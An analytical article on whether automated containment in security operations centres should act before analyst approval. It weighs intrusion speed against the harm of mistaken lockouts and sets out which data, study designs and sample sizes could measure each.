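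Security companies have reasons to publish only some of their data. They see thousands of intrusions and promote the fastest ones. They also see their own products' mistakes, but publishing how many customers were wrongly cut off would make those products look bad. Microsoft is unusual in giving numbers, claiming 99% and 99.99% confidence in its containment actions, but these figures don't show how long the mistakes lasted or what they disrupted.

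Both sides therefore argue mostly from extremes. Cases such as a 27-second breakout or a mass quarantine in 2010 don't show how much harm an approval delay or an automatic lockout does on average, but they are useful for setting limits. If some intruders steal data in six minutes, an organisation that relies on an analyst who is asleep has in effect decided to accept such thefts. If one bad verdict can disable a third of a state's hospitals, no software should be able to take the same action on thousands of machines before someone has checked the first few.

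For a single laptop or office account at night, the evidence leans towards acting before a person checks, at least where nobody is on duty and the wait can last until morning. The evidence for automatic action on shared servers is much weaker, especially where a well-staffed SOC needs only minutes to check. Nobody has published figures showing how many minutes of delay are too many.

### What SOCs would have to record

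A SOC could fill much of this gap with data it mostly has already. For each containment, it would need:

- when the software first had enough evidence to act
- when the request reached a person, and when that person answered
- what the intruder did in between
- whether the response was right, according to someone who investigated afterwards
- if it was wrong, whom it affected, how long it took anyone to notice and how long the repair took

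To estimate how much damage waiting for approval causes, researchers could compare similar intrusions at the same SOC that spent different lengths of time in the queue. One may wait five minutes and another two hours simply because the second arrived during a busy spell. If the second did much more damage, the extra wait is the likely reason. Comparing organisations that require approval with those that don't would be misleading, because they also differ in size, staff and the attacks they face. Researchers would have to measure the queue before the intrusion began, since a large attack fills the queue with its own alerts. They should also compare nights with nights, because attackers may choose the hours when fewer analysts are on duty.

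Researchers would need about 330 intrusions with short waits and 330 with long ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35% in the share of intruders who spread before containment. Few organisations have that many real intrusions, but a company that runs SOCs for hundreds of customers might collect them within a few years. If the effect of waiting were as large as the exponential example implies, about 20 of each would be enough.

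To measure mistaken responses, the SOC would have to link help-desk tickets to the automatic actions that caused them. It should also re-examine a random sample of actions that nobody complained about, because a server isolated by mistake may be used so rarely that nobody complains until the end of the quarter. The provider could then publish the number of mistakes per 1,000 containments and the hours of work lost, separately for laptops, ordinary accounts, administrator accounts and servers.

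Companies are unlikely to volunteer figures that make them look worse than competitors who publish nothing. Authorities that receive reports under NIS2 and DORA could ask for the containment times in every major incident and publish them without naming the companies. This data would cover the harm from delay only in attacks that became serious, and would still leave out smaller mistakes. Customers could obtain figures on those mistakes by requiring them in their contracts, since providers of automated response already log each action they take.
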